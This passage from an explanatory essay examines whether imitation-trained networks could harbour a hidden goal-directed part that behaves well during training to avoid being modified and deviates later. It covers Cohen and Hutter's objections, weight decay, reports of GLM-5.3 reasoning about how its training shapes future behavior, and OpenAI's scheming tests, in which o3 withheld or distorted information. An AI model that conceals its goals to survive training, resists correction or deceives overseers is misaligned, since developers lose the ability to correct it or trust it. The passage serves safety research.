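*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the case closest to M, a network that has its own goal and behaves well during training to avoid being modified. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples are about reinforcement learning, where a network takes actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. Applying the story to imitation requires a separate argument, and they see two gaps in it.

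The first is about what the goal-directed part believes. To behave well for the sake of later opportunities, it must think that it will still exist after the next update and that its present output affects what it becomes. Cohen and Hutter say that its task requires neither belief. It can do the task well while assuming that nothing exists beyond the current calculation.

The second gap is that good behavior may not protect the goal-directed part of the network from being trained away. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and during training the goal-directed part only approves that answer. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace it with a constant "yes", or to reuse its parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. It can't prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because its only real choice is whether to approve, which is far too little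 control to cancel an update to a huge number of parameters.

In the network with a dial, prediction errors don't favor M or H while the two agree, so any pressure to remove M has to come from something else. It could come from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a parameter that never helps prediction will fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after a million steps. This would destroy a trigger made of such parameters, but not one that depends on parameters the network also needs for honest predictions.

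Cohen and Hutter consider this kind of overlap. Suppose a network learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, then trains only on pictures. Its ability to name artists will fade, even if both tasks use the same parameters, because training keeps adjusting those parameters for pictures. They expect M's ability to decide whether to imitate to fade in the same way. Experiments would be needed to measure how fast it fades. The speed could matter a great deal, since M only has to last until the developers freeze the parameters. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive, and that reusing parameters across a network complicates it.

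### Models that reason about their own training

Some recent evidence bears on the first gap. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they read at the safety lab Apollo Research, from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. Højmark and Newman hadn't tried to elicit such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

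A trained network can therefore form the beliefs a waiting M would need, without anyone suggesting them. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers intended the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers don't want.

The finding is much weaker evidence about networks trained only to predict. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, during which the model had begun to produce long reasoning about how developers would evaluate and reward it. Reinforcement learning favors networks that take the consequences of their actions into account, whereas training on prediction alone scores each forecast against what came next, regardless of the forecast's effects. GLM-5.3 is not a counterexample to Cohen and Hutter's claim, because the claim covers only imitators and they regard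 agents that plan over the long term as a real danger. But their argument also assumes that the network imitates humans. If developers train a new network on transcripts like GLM-5.3's, a network that imitates them well will also reproduce this reasoning.

The AI company OpenAI has seen similar reasoning grow during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. By the end, the reasoning in some scenarios was so elaborate that the researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model can also reason incorrectly, for example by recognizing a test of its alignment but wrongly concluding that the test rewards following every instruction. An M that relied on such reasoning to recognize the end of training might deviate too early, while updates could still correct it.

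OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. In its controlled tests, additional training cut the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, though rare serious failures remained. Tests of this kind can measure behavior that occurs once in a few hundred trials. To be 95% confident that a network deviates less than once in a million predictions, testers would need about three million trials without a deviation. Even that many trials would be little evidence about an M whose trigger never occurs in the tests.
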